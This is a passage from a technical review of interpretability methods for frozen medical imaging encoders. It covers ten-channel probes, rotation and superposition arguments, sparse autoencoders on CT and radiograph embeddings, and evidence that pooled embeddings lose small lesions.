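Suppose the difference between positive and negative scans points in a random direction relative to the 512 channels, and the channels are independent and equally noisy. The ten channels with the largest positive differences would then hold about 12% of the squared separation, so using them alone would reduce d′ to about 34% of its full value. If the full embedding reached an AUROC of 0.90, those ten channels would reach only 0.67. For them to reach 0.839, the full embedding would need an AUROC of about 0.998.

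That is implausibly high, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Findings may line up with certain channels, or the channels may be far from independent. If most of the variation in the embedding runs along a few directions, and each channel mixes several of these, then many sets of ten channels would contain most of the information about a finding.

A random rotation of the stored embeddings could separate the two explanations. Each new channel would be a mixture of all 512 old ones. The rotation wouldn't change the scores of the mean-difference probe on all the channels, because its weights would rotate with the embeddings. One would then rank the new channels and fit CCP-10 again. A large drop would mean the original channels are special. If the score stayed near 0.84, ten channels would be enough only because the embedding is so redundant, and which ten they are would be little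 evidence of where Merlin encodes a finding. The same test would work on Pillar-0.

### Chest findings in an abdominal encoder

With chest labels, ten Merlin channels reached 0.733 on CT-RATE and 0.605 at Duke, while ten Pillar-0 channels reached 0.798 and 0.686. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the encoder has to be trained on the anatomy where the findings occur.

Most of the fall to 0.605 comes from the move between hospitals. Merlin's probes lost 0.128 between Istanbul and Duke, and Pillar-0's lost 0.112 even though Pillar-0 was trained on chests. Using Merlin instead of Pillar-0 lowers the score by 0.065 in Istanbul and 0.081 at Duke, but anatomy is only one of the differences between the two encoders. Pillar-0 also had more than five times as many training scans, a different architecture and finer image resolution. Reading chest findings from Pillar-0's abdomen-pelvis version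 would change the anatomy while keeping the architecture the same.

Merlin's training data also covered some of the chest, since abdominal scans include the bottom of the lungs and the training reports have a section on the lower thorax. Blankemeier and colleagues fitted linear probes for 24 findings on 57,468 chest scans, and Merlin matched the chest encoder CT-FM in this test.

Ten channels may miss more of this information in Merlin than in Pillar-0. Myronenko and colleagues cite a trained classifier on frozen Merlin that reached 0.798 on CT-RATE's 3,039 validation volumes, 0.065 above CCP-10. (CCP-10 also scored 0.798 on Pillar-0, by coincidence.) The developers of another encoder, VoxelFM, built the classifier and appear to have used a small attention layer instead of a weighted sum. The gap therefore reflects a more flexible classifier and far more labels, as well as more channels.

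Merlin would look much worse if judged by zero-shot scores. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) reports its zero-shot AUROCs on chest scans from another cohort, including 0.501 for medical material, 0.535 for lung nodules and 0.618 for atelectasis. But CT-CLIP, which was trained on chest scans, did little better on the same cohort and was worse than Merlin on atelectasis, lung opacity and scarring. Poor prompts or a change of hospital could explain such low scores.

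### Which dimensions of BiomedCLIP carry modality and anatomy

In a separate study, *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026*, Wang, Zhang and Mehta (2026) do compare short lists of channels with the full embedding. For a 2026 challenge on describing medical images, they examined BiomedCLIP, an encoder that was trained on fifteen million biomedical images and captions and produces a 512-channel embedding. They trained several classifiers on all 512 channels to sort images by modality (CT, X-ray, MRI, ultrasound, angiography, PET or other). They then ranked the channels by their importance in these classifiers and fitted a new logistic regression to the top ones.

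| Channels used | Accuracy in identifying the modality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.95 |

With 64 channels, the classifier was about as accurate as with all 512, although a more flexible classifier on the full embedding reached 0.972. For eight body regions, such as the chest and the skull, separate linear probes had an F1 of 0.799 on all the channels and 0.783 on 64.

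These results support the claim that a small part of an embedding can be enough, but not that about ten channels are enough. Eight channels were clearly too few for modality. However, one list had to serve all seven modality classes, and 64 divided by seven is about nine, so a separate short list for each modality might have worked. The probes could also give negative weights to channels, which CCP's ranking makes unlikely.

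The study has no control with randomly chosen channels. Its 64 channels make up 12.5% of the 512-channel embedding, and in the photograph experiments by Nanda and colleagues, random subsets of about that size sometimes did nearly as well as the whole layer. Modality is also easier to predict than most findings, because it affects the whole image, whereas a lung nodule may occupy a tiny part of a scan.

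### Reports from ten-channel detections

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also turned CCP-10's decisions into written reports. They took the most common findings section in the training reports, which describes a normal chest, and added a stock sentence for each finding detected. A program that extracts findings from text gave these reports a micro-averaged F1 of 0.549, compared with 0.184 for CT-CHAT, a language model connected to CT-CLIP. Myronenko and colleagues list the CT-CHAT figure as a macro average, which gives every finding equal weight. The template's macro average is 0.492, still well above CT-CHAT's, but CT-CHAT is a weak baseline. CT-AGRG, which also detects findings first and then writes a sentence for each, scores 0.501, and Myronenko and colleagues' own model scores 0.592. The template's F1 mostly measures the detector, because the template repeats the detector's decisions, and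 a stock sentence can't describe the size or position of a patient's nodule. The wording scores are even less informative, because reports on unrelated patients have a BLEU-1 of 0.385 against each other. BLEU-1 measures how many of a report's words also appear in the radiologist's version, and it is 0.483 for the template and 0.373 for CT-CHAT.

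## Sparse autoencoders: learned features instead of raw channels

CCP-10 selects from an encoder's existing channels. If a finding corresponds to a direction that isn't aligned with any single channel, a list of channels describes it awkwardly, even when the list predicts the finding well. Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to look for such directions by learning a new set of features from the embeddings. They have applied this method to several medical encoders, including Merlin. The group that worked on Merlin views single channels differently from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues.

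### Rotating an embedding

Rotating all scan and report embeddings together leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, because a rotation R preserves the dot product of a scan embedding x and a report embedding t:

(Rx)·(Rt) = x·t

Suppose an embedding has two channels, x₁ for effusion and x₂ for emphysema. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with A = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and B = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

| Scan | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel A | Channel B |
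|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Emphysema only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A report that mentions only an effusion has the embedding (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Both before and after the rotation, its dot product is 1 with the effusion-only scan and 0 with the emphysema-only scan. The loss is therefore the same whether each finding has its own channel or the two are mixed across channels.

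Rotating the embedding can change a channel ranking. If the four kinds of scan are equally common, channel 1 has an AUROC of 1 for effusion and channel 2 has 0.5. After the rotation, A and B both have 0.875, because each also responds to emphysema. A mean-difference probe on both channels still separates the scans perfectly, since it gives A and B equal weight and their sum is proportional to the old channel 1. But the AUROC of a probe limited to one channel drops from 1 to 0.875, even though the embedding contains the same information.

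### What could favour the original channels

Other parts of a network do treat channels separately. Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero in each channel. In the example, such a layer could output channels 1 and 2 but not channel A, which is negative for emphysema. Common optimisers such as Adam also adjust the step size for each weight separately, so training may proceed differently along the original axes than along rotated ones, even though the loss is the same.

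Pillar-0's pooling is another reason training could favour axes that suit common findings. It appears to keep each channel's highest value over all positions. Suppose one region of a scan has the values (3, 0) and another has (0, 3). Pooling gives (3, 3), and rotating that result by 45 degrees gives (0, 4.24). Rotating both regions' values before pooling gives (2.12, 2.12). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the encoder can output.

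The case is weaker for the Merlin channels that CCP-10 uses. Merlin is built on a ResNet, which in its standard form applies a ReLU before averaging the regions into 2,048 pooled numbers, so those numbers have natural axes. But if Merlin then computes its 512 contrastive channels as plain weighted sums of the pooled numbers, one could rotate the weights without changing the loss, and only the optimiser would favour some axes over others.

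This shows only that findings might line up with channels. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues go further and suggest that contrastive training "concentrates finding information in sparse coordinates", but they don't report a test on rotated embeddings. The random-rotation test proposed earlier for Merlin would check this claim. To make a random rotation, one fills a square matrix with random numbers from a bell curve and adjusts its columns so they are perpendicular and have length one. Repeating the test with, say, a hundred such matrices would show how much the result varies.

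If Pillar-0's full embedding reaches an AUROC of 0.833, the assumptions used for Merlin (independent, equally noisy channels and a finding in a random direction) imply that the ten best of its 1,152 channels would hold about 6.5% of the squared separation and reach an AUROC of about 0.60. If rotated versions scored near 0.60 rather than near CCP-10's 0.798, that would show that the original channels are special.

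Two details could distort the comparison. After a rotation, about half of the informative channels are likely to have lower values when a finding is present, and CCP's ranking ignores those, so both versions should rank channels by distance from chance. A few channels with a very large spread could also dominate the rotated channels, because each rotated channel contains a share of them. Scaling all channels to the same spread before rotating would prevent this.

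### More features than channels

Rotating an embedding back would undo the kind of mixing in the table. But if the encoder represents more features than it has channels, which researchers call *superposition*, no rotation can give each feature its own channel.

Two channels can hold three findings if each finding has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for effusion, (−0.5, 0.87) for emphysema and (−0.5, −0.87) for a nodule. Each finding's score is the dot product of the scan's embedding with that finding's direction. A scan with only emphysema scores −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only emphysema. A scan with emphysema and a nodule has the embedding (−1, 0) and scores −1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the right findings at half strength. A scan with all three has the embedding (0, 0), the same as a normal scan.

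Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. It also works better with more channels, because random directions are then closer to orthogonal. With 512 channels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so an encoder could fit far more than 512 directions that barely interfere with one another.

The 18 CT-RATE findings would fit into 1,152 channels without superposition. But the reports Pillar-0 learned from also describe normal anatomy, devices, past operations, and the size and position of each abnormality, so the encoder may have many more than 18 things to represent.

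In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) tested the related assumption that features add up, using MedCLIP, an encoder trained on chest radiographs and reports. They placed two radiographs in opposite corners of a blank image, embedded the combined image, and fitted the result as a weighted sum of the two radiographs' separate embeddings. Across 100,000 pairs, the weights averaged 0.49 each, and the fitted sum had a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 with the actual embedding.

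This is decent evidence of additivity, although the weights varied widely (standard deviation about 0.32). Renzulli and colleagues don't report the cosine for unrelated radiographs, which may already be high if all chest radiographs have similar embeddings. The test also can't measure how many features MedCLIP represents, so it doesn't establish superposition in the strict sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

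A sparse autoencoder learns from embeddings alone, without labels. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common versions, which share an encoder and a decoder but differ in the rule that keeps features sparse.

The autoencoder's own encoder first computes a score for each learned feature as a weighted sum of the channels:

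z = W_enc x + b_enc

There are usually several times as many features as channels. The sparsity rule then sets most scores to zero. In the ReLU version, negative scores become zero and a penalty during training keeps the others small. The *Top-K* version keeps only the K highest scores. The resulting values are the feature activations, a.

Each feature also has its own direction in the embedding. The decoder multiplies every active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding:

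x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m)

where m is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which the Top-K version doesn't need because it limits the number of active features directly.

A three-feature autoencoder with the directions from the superposition example separates three findings that share two channels, though imperfectly. For the scan with emphysema alone, the activations are 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding exactly. For the scan with emphysema and a nodule, the activations are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the decoder returns (−0.5, 0) instead of (−1, 0), a squared error of 0.25.

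The sparsity penalty also helps determine the rotation of the axes, which the contrastive loss does not. In the first example, the absolute values for the effusion-only scan add up to 1 along the original axes and 1.41 along the rotated ones. The penalty would therefore be lower for the original axes, where one feature describes one finding. But it can also merge findings. If effusion and collapsed lung tissue nearly always occur together in the training scans, one feature for both is sparser than two.

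Some recent autoencoders use nested dictionaries, known as *Matryoshka* dictionaries. In a dictionary of 8,192 features, for example, the first 128 have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, and so do the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set. This encourages broad features at the start of the list and more specific ones later.

### Ten learned features for anatomy

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from two frozen image encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. For each encoder they tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. They kept all scans from three of the ten institutions for testing.

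| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw channels | 1,536 | 1,024 |
| AUROC with the full embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Share of that AUROC kept by ten learned features | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| Implied AUROC with ten features | about 0.80 | about 0.75 |
| Share of the margin over chance | about 73% | about 61% |

The published percentages measure AUROC from zero, although chance is 0.5. When AUROC is measured from 0.5, ten features lose more than a quarter of the full embedding's advantage over chance for BiomedParse and nearly two fifths for DINOv3. Using all the learned features in the best configurations still loses about 22% and 15%, respectively, so some of the loss comes from the autoencoder rather than the limit of ten features.

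For comparison, CCP-10 keeps about 89% of the trained head's margin over chance on Pillar-0. This doesn't show that raw channels are better than learned features, because the tasks are different. Wesp and colleagues classified anatomy, such as which organs are visible in a slice, and their dataset excludes pathological cases. An organ usually fills much more of a slice than a nodule does. They also don't report a score for ten raw channels, so we can't tell from their results whether the learned features improved on the raw channels.

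Their random-weight control is the most useful part of the study. They trained autoencoders on embeddings from an untrained BiomedParse network with random weights. These autoencoders explained 59% to 92% of the variation in their embeddings, compared with 89% to 94% for trained BiomedParse. Because the ranges overlap, good reconstruction is no evidence that the features mean anything.

Features from the random network classified anatomy with an AUROC of 0.606 to 0.651, compared with about 0.82 for the best features from trained BiomedParse. The random network therefore achieved up to nearly half of the trained network's margin over chance. It probably preserves simple properties such as brightness and body outline, which differ between a slice through the head and one through the pelvis. Alain and Bengio also found that random layers helped their digit probes.

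The control gives less support for the claim that the features are specific. Wesp and colleagues scored each feature by how similar the organs are in the ten slices that activate it most, and how few organs those slices contain. Averaged over a dictionary's ten best features, the scores ranged from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3 and 0.038 to 0.202 for the random, untrained network. They say that the random network falls well below both trained ones, but its whole range lies within BiomedParse's, so some settings gave BiomedParse features no more specific than the random network's.

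The score also doesn't require the ten slices to come from different patients. At the most specific level of the DINOv3 dictionary, the median feature is active on 152 slices, while an average scan in this dataset has about 490. A feature could therefore score well by responding to neighbouring slices from a single person.

### Learned features and raw channels on chest radiographs

The first chest radiograph study of this kind appears to be *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal et al., 2024), which introduced SAE-Rad. According to Wesp and colleagues, it showed that a small number of learned features can represent clinical concepts and support report writing, though it used only one encoder and relied on report text to label the features.

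Renzulli and colleagues compared learned features directly with raw channels, which the anatomy study did not do. They expanded MedCLIP's 512 channels into 8,192 learned features, of which about 16 are active for a typical radiograph. They calculated how strongly each feature and each channel correlates with the labels in CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs, using a test set with 200 images for each class.

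Renzulli and colleagues measure the selectivity of a feature or channel by dividing its absolute correlations with the labels by their sum and computing the entropy of the result. Equal correlations with 2^H labels would give an entropy of H bits, so lower values mean greater selectivity. The average was 2.25 bits for learned features and 2.38 for raw channels, equivalent to about 4.8 and 5.2 labels. Learned features were slightly more selective, but a typical one was still far from responding to a single finding. The autoencoder settings were chosen using this measure on the same test set, which gives the learned features an advantage.

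In a second comparison, MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, named each learned feature and raw channel from the radiographs that activate it most. MedGemma then used the name to pick out activating images from a mixed set, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The learned features yielded 21 distinct names with an accuracy above 70%, while the raw channels yielded two.

The gap is smaller than it looks because there are 16 times as many learned features as raw channels. If MedGemma named all of them, it produced 2.6 good distinct names per 1,000 learned features and 3.9 per 1,000 raw channels. About 30% of the learned features never activate, and excluding those raises their rate to about 3.7. Renzulli and colleagues removed duplicate names, so these rates understate how many features have an accurate name. Their accuracy curves, which adjust for the number of features, show that a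 larger share of learned features than of raw channels has high accuracy. The evidence modestly favours learned features.

*CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to a chest radiograph classifier and filtered 1.5 million candidate features down to about 5,000. These features are hard to interpret as evidence about images because the input includes an embedding of the radiologist's report as well as the radiograph. A feature that responds to effusion could be detecting the word "effusion" in the report. The diagnostic labels also come from the reports, so a classifier built on these features may partly be predicting the labels from the text that supplied them.

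### Two readings of Merlin

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained an autoencoder on embeddings from Merlin, the encoder in which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues assign each finding to ten channels. *Glyph* calls the dimensions of such embeddings "polysemantic", meaning that one dimension typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts. It gives this as the reason for using an autoencoder but doesn't test the claim.

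| | CCP-10 | Glyph |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Merlin used | 512 contrastive channels | 2,048 pooled numbers |
| Labels needed to find the channels or features | yes | no |
| Result of the search | ten channels for each of 30 findings | 343 learned features, 40 active per scan |
| Prediction task | findings in the current scan | 141 diagnoses first recorded one to four years later |
| Mean AUROC | 0.839 | 0.73, the same as the full embedding |

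The two groups used different outputs of Merlin, so the 512 channels could be cleaner than the 2,048 numbers. But the claims are compatible even if both sets are full of mixtures. Suppose each of ten channels rises by 1 with an effusion and by 1 with one other condition, a different one for each channel. No single channel is specific to effusion, but the sum of all ten rises by 10 with an effusion and by only 1 with any one of the other conditions, so it is a good detector.

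Pillar-0's published lists look like this, and some channels are used for as many as five findings. A good score for a ten-channel probe shows that the sum of the channels is informative, but not that any single channel has a meaning of its own.

Glyph's features are more likely than raw channels to represent single concepts, but some also mix several findings. One feature represents ascites (fluid in the abdomen), while another combines ascites, swelling throughout the body and pleural effusion. A third combines atherosclerosis with disease of the colon. Holland and colleagues say that such mixtures could come from the encoder, from an autoencoder that failed to separate two features, or from conditions that often occur together in patients. Their results can't distinguish these explanations.

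The autoencoder also found surprisingly few features. It learned only 343, although the dictionary had room for 8,192, and that is fewer than the number of channels in either of Merlin's embeddings. With 40 active per scan, an average feature is active in about 12% of scans. Superposition predicts more features than channels, which these results don't show. However, the autoencoder learned from 15,331 scans, so rare features may have had too few examples. The same method found 3,315 features in 4,096-dimensional embeddings of the radiology reports.

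Features learned without labels can reveal patterns nobody thought to label. One of Glyph's features, I76, predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, although the reports didn't consistently mention what it responds to. Radiologists looked at the scans that activated it and saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. CCP could not have found this pattern, because it can only rank channels for findings that already have labels. Another feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 later diagnoses. Holland and colleagues covered parts of 15 scans and found that I87 depended most on the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins, but they still can't say what it represents.

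The obvious next experiment is to run the CCP ranking on Merlin's 343 learned features, its 2,048 pooled numbers and its 512 contrastive channels, with the same 30 findings and calibration scans. Random directions would serve as a control. If learned features are closer to the units in which Merlin represents findings, the best single feature should clearly beat the best single channel. Scores for sets of ten may be less informative, because ten channels added together can also score well even if each one mixes several signals.

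### Names written by a language model

Learned features have no names, so most studies now use a language model to describe them. For each feature, Wesp and colleagues showed MedGemma five slices, along with details such as the type of scan and the anatomy. A separate run of MedGemma was then given five descriptions and ranked the right one first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

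This test is fairly easy. The 100 features were the most specific in each dictionary, and the second run was given the same slices that the first had described. The wrong answers came from other features chosen at random, so the choice might be between a description of an abdominal CT and one of a brain MRI. When Wesp and colleagues used the descriptions to search for abdominal CT slices in an elderly patient, BiomedParse's features returned slices of the chest. That was their only example query, so it doesn't show how often such searches fail.

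Holland and colleagues used a harder test. For each feature, a language model read the reports of 20 scans with high activation and 20 with almost none, then wrote a description. The model then used that description to sort reports from new patients, and the feature passed if at least 75% were sorted correctly. Among the features that predicted later disease, 88.6% of those learned from reports passed, but only 52.5% of those learned from images. Some failures, such as that of I76, were due more to the reports than to the features.

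Even an accurate name may describe only part of a feature's behaviour, because the name is based on scans that activate the feature strongly. A feature named "severe pulmonary edema" might also respond weakly to any haze in the lungs. CCP avoids this problem by starting from a labelled finding and measuring each channel's AUROC over all calibration scans, including those that activate the channel weakly.

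### How many features a finding has

The number of features for a finding depends partly on the dictionary. Renzulli and colleagues' 21 best names include five for pleural effusion:

- right-sided, with possible loculations (separate pockets of fluid)
- right-sided, with loculations
- right-sided, with underlying lung opacity
- right-sided, with pulmonary edema
- large and left-sided, with possible loculation

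A smaller dictionary might have had a single feature for effusion, and a larger one might have divided it further. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. A sparse autoencoder therefore can't give a definite count of the places where an encoder represents effusion, and neither can CCP with its choice of ten.

The settings also involve a trade-off. Wesp and colleagues tried 32 configurations on DINOv3 and selected one that ranked first for how specific its features were but eleventh for how well those features classified anatomy. Holland and colleagues found that allowing more active features per scan improved reconstruction and increased the number of features in use. They chose 40 because the gains beyond that were small, but a different choice would have given a different list of features. Tang and colleagues trained 100 separate models from different random starts. They don't report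 how many features reappeared across models, which would help distinguish features that come from the encoder from those that come from a particular training run.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the ReLU version, a larger dictionary can't always separate a concept either. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the embedding, so if it is active for two scans, it is also active for any scan on the straight line between them. Suppose the embedding arranges scans along a line by heart size, from small through normal to enlarged. A feature that is active for both small and enlarged hearts is then active for normal ones too, and requiring several such features to be active together doesn't exclude the normal hearts. "Abnormal heart size" would need at least two separate features, one for each end, however large the dictionary is.

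## Small lesions that the pooled embedding loses

Channel rankings, ablations and sparse autoencoders all work on an embedding that the encoder has already pooled. If pooling removes the information about a small nodule, no later analysis of the channels can recover it. Two studies from 2026 found that pooled embeddings represent small, faint lesions poorly. Pooling is a likely cause, but neither study fully rules out other explanations.

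### How pooling dilutes a lesion

Suppose an encoder divides a scan into 1,024 regions and computes one number for each. In healthy tissue, the numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lesion occupies one region and raises that region's number by 5. That number alone would separate scans with and without the lesion almost perfectly.

Averaging all 1,024 numbers changes this. The lesion raises the average by only 5/1,024, or about 0.005. Averaging also reduces the noise, but only to 1/√1,024, or 1/32, and only if the regions vary independently. The separation is therefore

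d′ = (5/1,024) / (1/32) ≈ 0.16

which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54. If whole scans also differ from one another, perhaps because of body size, by an offset with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging can't remove that offset and the AUROC falls to 0.51.

A lesion that raises k of N regions by s gives d′ = ks/√N. A faint change of s = 2 across 64 of 1,024 regions therefore gives d′ = 4 and an AUROC above 0.99. Averaging makes large findings, even faint ones, easier to detect than small findings that stand out.

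Pillar-0 appears to keep each channel's highest value instead of the average. This preserves a small lesion only if its value exceeds the highest healthy value, which is typically about 3.2 among 1,024 regions. The table gives the AUROC in this example for a lesion occupying one region.

| Lesion's effect on its region | That region alone | Average of all regions | Highest value over all regions |
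|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

Keeping the highest value makes the conspicuous lesion in the last row detectable, but not the faint one in the first. The faint lesion would be hard to find even without pooling, because about 23 healthy regions exceed 2 by chance in every scan. A standard statistical bound shows that no way of combining the 1,024 numbers can reach an AUROC of 0.61. Most of the difference between 0.92 and 0.54 comes from not knowing which region has the lesion.

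Real encoders compute many numbers per region and exchange information between regions before pooling, which can make a lesion stand out more than it does here.

### Marks on half a million radiographs

*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests five frozen vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and output an embedding for each patch, plus a global embedding that summarises them all. RAD-DINO was trained on radiographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on ordinary photographs, and BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP on medical images paired with text.

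The researchers added a small mark to half of the images and trained linear probes to tell the marked images from the clean ones. The marks included dots, short lines, small blurred squares, and faint patterns that imitate lung disease. The images came from three collections with 492,724 frontal radiographs, but for the largest collection the researchers trained the probes on a sample of 49,998. For comparison, a 4 mm nodule covers about 0.01% of a chest radiograph.

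They fitted one probe to the global embedding, one to the average of all patches, and one to the average of only the patches the mark touched. The table gives AUROC ranges across the five encoders on one of the collections.

| Mark (share of the image) | Global embedding | Average of all patches | Patches at the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 4 × 4 pixels (0.0015%) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 |
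| Fine mesh, 32 × 32 pixels (0.1%) | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Directional blur, 64 × 64 pixels (0.39%) | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 |

The abstract gives scores of 0.500 to 0.524 for the global embeddings on these marks, but this range leaves out some higher results from the experiment. MedSigLIP reached 0.604 on squares of 8 × 8 pixels and 0.770 on the largest blur. The global embeddings miss the smallest marks almost completely but detect some of the larger ones.

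An ordinary disease benchmark would not reveal this weakness. On the same three collections, the global embeddings scored between 0.642 and 0.913 for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, and lung lesions. Adding a mark to the test images lowered each encoder's average score across all conditions by at most 0.0013.

The near-perfect patch scores for the 4-pixel blur are hard to believe. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned to detect this blur reached only 0.685. BiomedCLIP shrinks each image to 224 pixels across, which makes the blurred square less than one pixel wide, yet its patch probe scored 0.998. The paper defines the patch-level average for marked images but doesn't say which patches it uses in clean images. If the patches were chosen differently in the two groups, the probe's score could partly reflect that difference instead of the blur.

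Another experiment in the paper supports this doubt. When Muthyala and colleagues added marks after resizing the images for each encoder, neither the patches nor the global embedding revealed a 4-pixel mark. For marks of 16 and 32 pixels, the patch probes scored 0.692 to 0.994 and the global embeddings 0.505 to 0.895. The patches still did better, but by a smaller and more plausible margin.

To check whether the problem is specific to transformers, the researchers also tested a frozen ResNet-50, which scored 0.500 on the small blurs. This network also takes images shrunk to 224 pixels, which makes even the 8-pixel blur less than two pixels wide. The resizing may have removed the blur before the network processed it. Since they didn't probe the ResNet's regional outputs, this control can't show that pooling was responsible.

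### Calcifications, nodules and masses

Inserted marks only simulate disease, so Muthyala and colleagues also used 3,543 radiographs on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They analysed 1,462 boxes containing calcifications (typically 0.07% of the image), nodules (0.19%) and masses (2.1%).

The first experiment tested whether the global embedding could identify images with a given type of lesion, and compared images with smaller and larger lesions. Larger lesions were easier to identify in 14 of 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type. The gap was widest for RAD-DINO on nodules, with an AUROC of 0.611 for small nodules and 0.854 for large ones. Patients with large nodules may also have other visible abnormalities, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

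They then fitted probes to tell the boxed lesions from random regions of the same size in images without that type of lesion. The probes on the global embedding and on the average of all patches used only a summary of the whole image, while the third probe used the patches inside the box. The ranges again cover the five encoders.

| Lesion | Global embedding | Average of all patches | Patches inside the box |
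|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.658–0.811 | 0.698–0.809 | 0.900–0.975 |
| Nodule | 0.688–0.836 | 0.737–0.841 | 0.899–0.964 |
| Mass | 0.562–0.862 | 0.680–0.820 | 0.948–0.991 |

The patches inside the box did better in every case, by 0.119 to 0.387, but dilution doesn't explain everything in this table. A typical mass covers about thirty times the area of a typical calcification, so masses should suffer least from pooling. Yet averaged over the encoders, the global embedding scored lowest for masses, at 0.73, compared with 0.75 for calcifications and 0.76 for nodules. Only 160 boxes contained masses, 31 of them in the test set, which makes the scores imprecise and may have left the probes with too few examples.

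The patch probe also had a large advantage because the radiologists' boxes supplied the location. Muthyala and colleagues acknowledge this and describe its scores as an upper bound. A working system would have to search the whole image, which has room for about 500 regions the size of a typical nodule. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of healthy regions, it would produce about five false alarms per image.

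The random regions may have made the task even easier. The researchers matched their size to the boxes but don't mention matching their position. Nodules lie in the lungs, but a random region may fall on a shoulder or the abdomen. If half of the random regions lay outside the lungs, a probe that recognised only lung tissue would have an AUROC of 0.75. Comparing each box with the same position in other patients' images would remove this advantage.

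The paper lists several other limits. All the boxed images come from one collection, which some of the encoders may have seen during training. Only the calcifications are about as small as the inserted marks. A nonlinear classifier might find information in the global embedding that these linear probes missed.

A model can use patch outputs without being given a box. Muthyala and colleagues cite CheXFound, a radiograph encoder whose trained attention layer combines patch outputs with the global embedding. Combining them improved disease classification over methods that used only the global embedding.

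### Ten CT encoders with the same weak spot

For CT, the broadest evidence comes from Chevli and colleagues, whose penalised probes on ten frozen encoders provided an earlier comparison for CCP-10. They used CT-RATE, the Duke scans and 3,001 scans from their own hospital, which none of the encoders had seen. They sorted all labels into six types: calcifications, devices, fluid and changes in organ size, diffuse texture changes, focal lesions such as nodules, and bone abnormalities.

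Devices were the easiest to detect for every encoder, and focal lesions were the hardest. Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree, was 0.89 for the order of difficulty across encoders. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. With ten encoders, 0.89 implies an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between any two of them. (The paper's discussion gives the same 0.89 for agreement across the three groups of scans, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

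Kendall's W uses only the order of the six types, so it doesn't show how much the encoders differ in accuracy. But Chevli and colleagues report that scores varied much more between findings than between encoders.

They report the results for individual nodule types as *skill*, which is based on average precision. To calculate average precision, sort the scans by score, go down the list, and at each positive scan note what share of the scans so far are positive. The average of these shares is the average precision, AP. A random order gives a value close to the prevalence π, so skill subtracts the prevalence and rescales the result to make a perfect ranking equal 1:

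skill = (AP − π) / (1 − π)

The five scans in the earlier example, ordered from highest to lowest score, were positive, positive, negative, positive and negative. The shares at the three positive scans are 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is 0.92. With a prevalence of 0.6, the skill is 0.79.

| Type of nodule | Skill |
|---|---|
| Solid | 0.26 |
| Ground-glass (a faint haze) | 0.05 |
| Part-solid (a haze with a solid core) | 0.02 |

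Chevli and colleagues say that the two fainter types approach chance, but skill is a poor measure of this. Although the formula adjusts for prevalence, the same AUROC gives a lower skill for a rarer finding. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a skill of about 0.28 when 30% of scans have the finding, but only about 0.03 when 2% do. Ground-glass and part-solid nodules are probably much rarer than solid ones, so rarity alone could explain much of the difference in the table.

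Their comparisons within the same organ are more convincing because they use AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence. Each one pairs a conspicuous finding with a subtler one, such as an effusion with a thickened pleura, or a solid nodule with a fainter one. On average, AUROC was 0.18 higher for the conspicuous finding when the two differed mainly in contrast, and 0.16 higher when they differed mainly in extent, as with diffuse and focal ground-glass changes. The conspicuous finding scored higher in all seven comparisons and in 68 of the 70 results for individual encoders.

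The direction of the results is hard to dismiss, although the pairs don't fully separate contrast from extent. An effusion usually has a larger volume than a thickened pleura as well as a different density, and heavy calcification is both larger and brighter than faint calcification.

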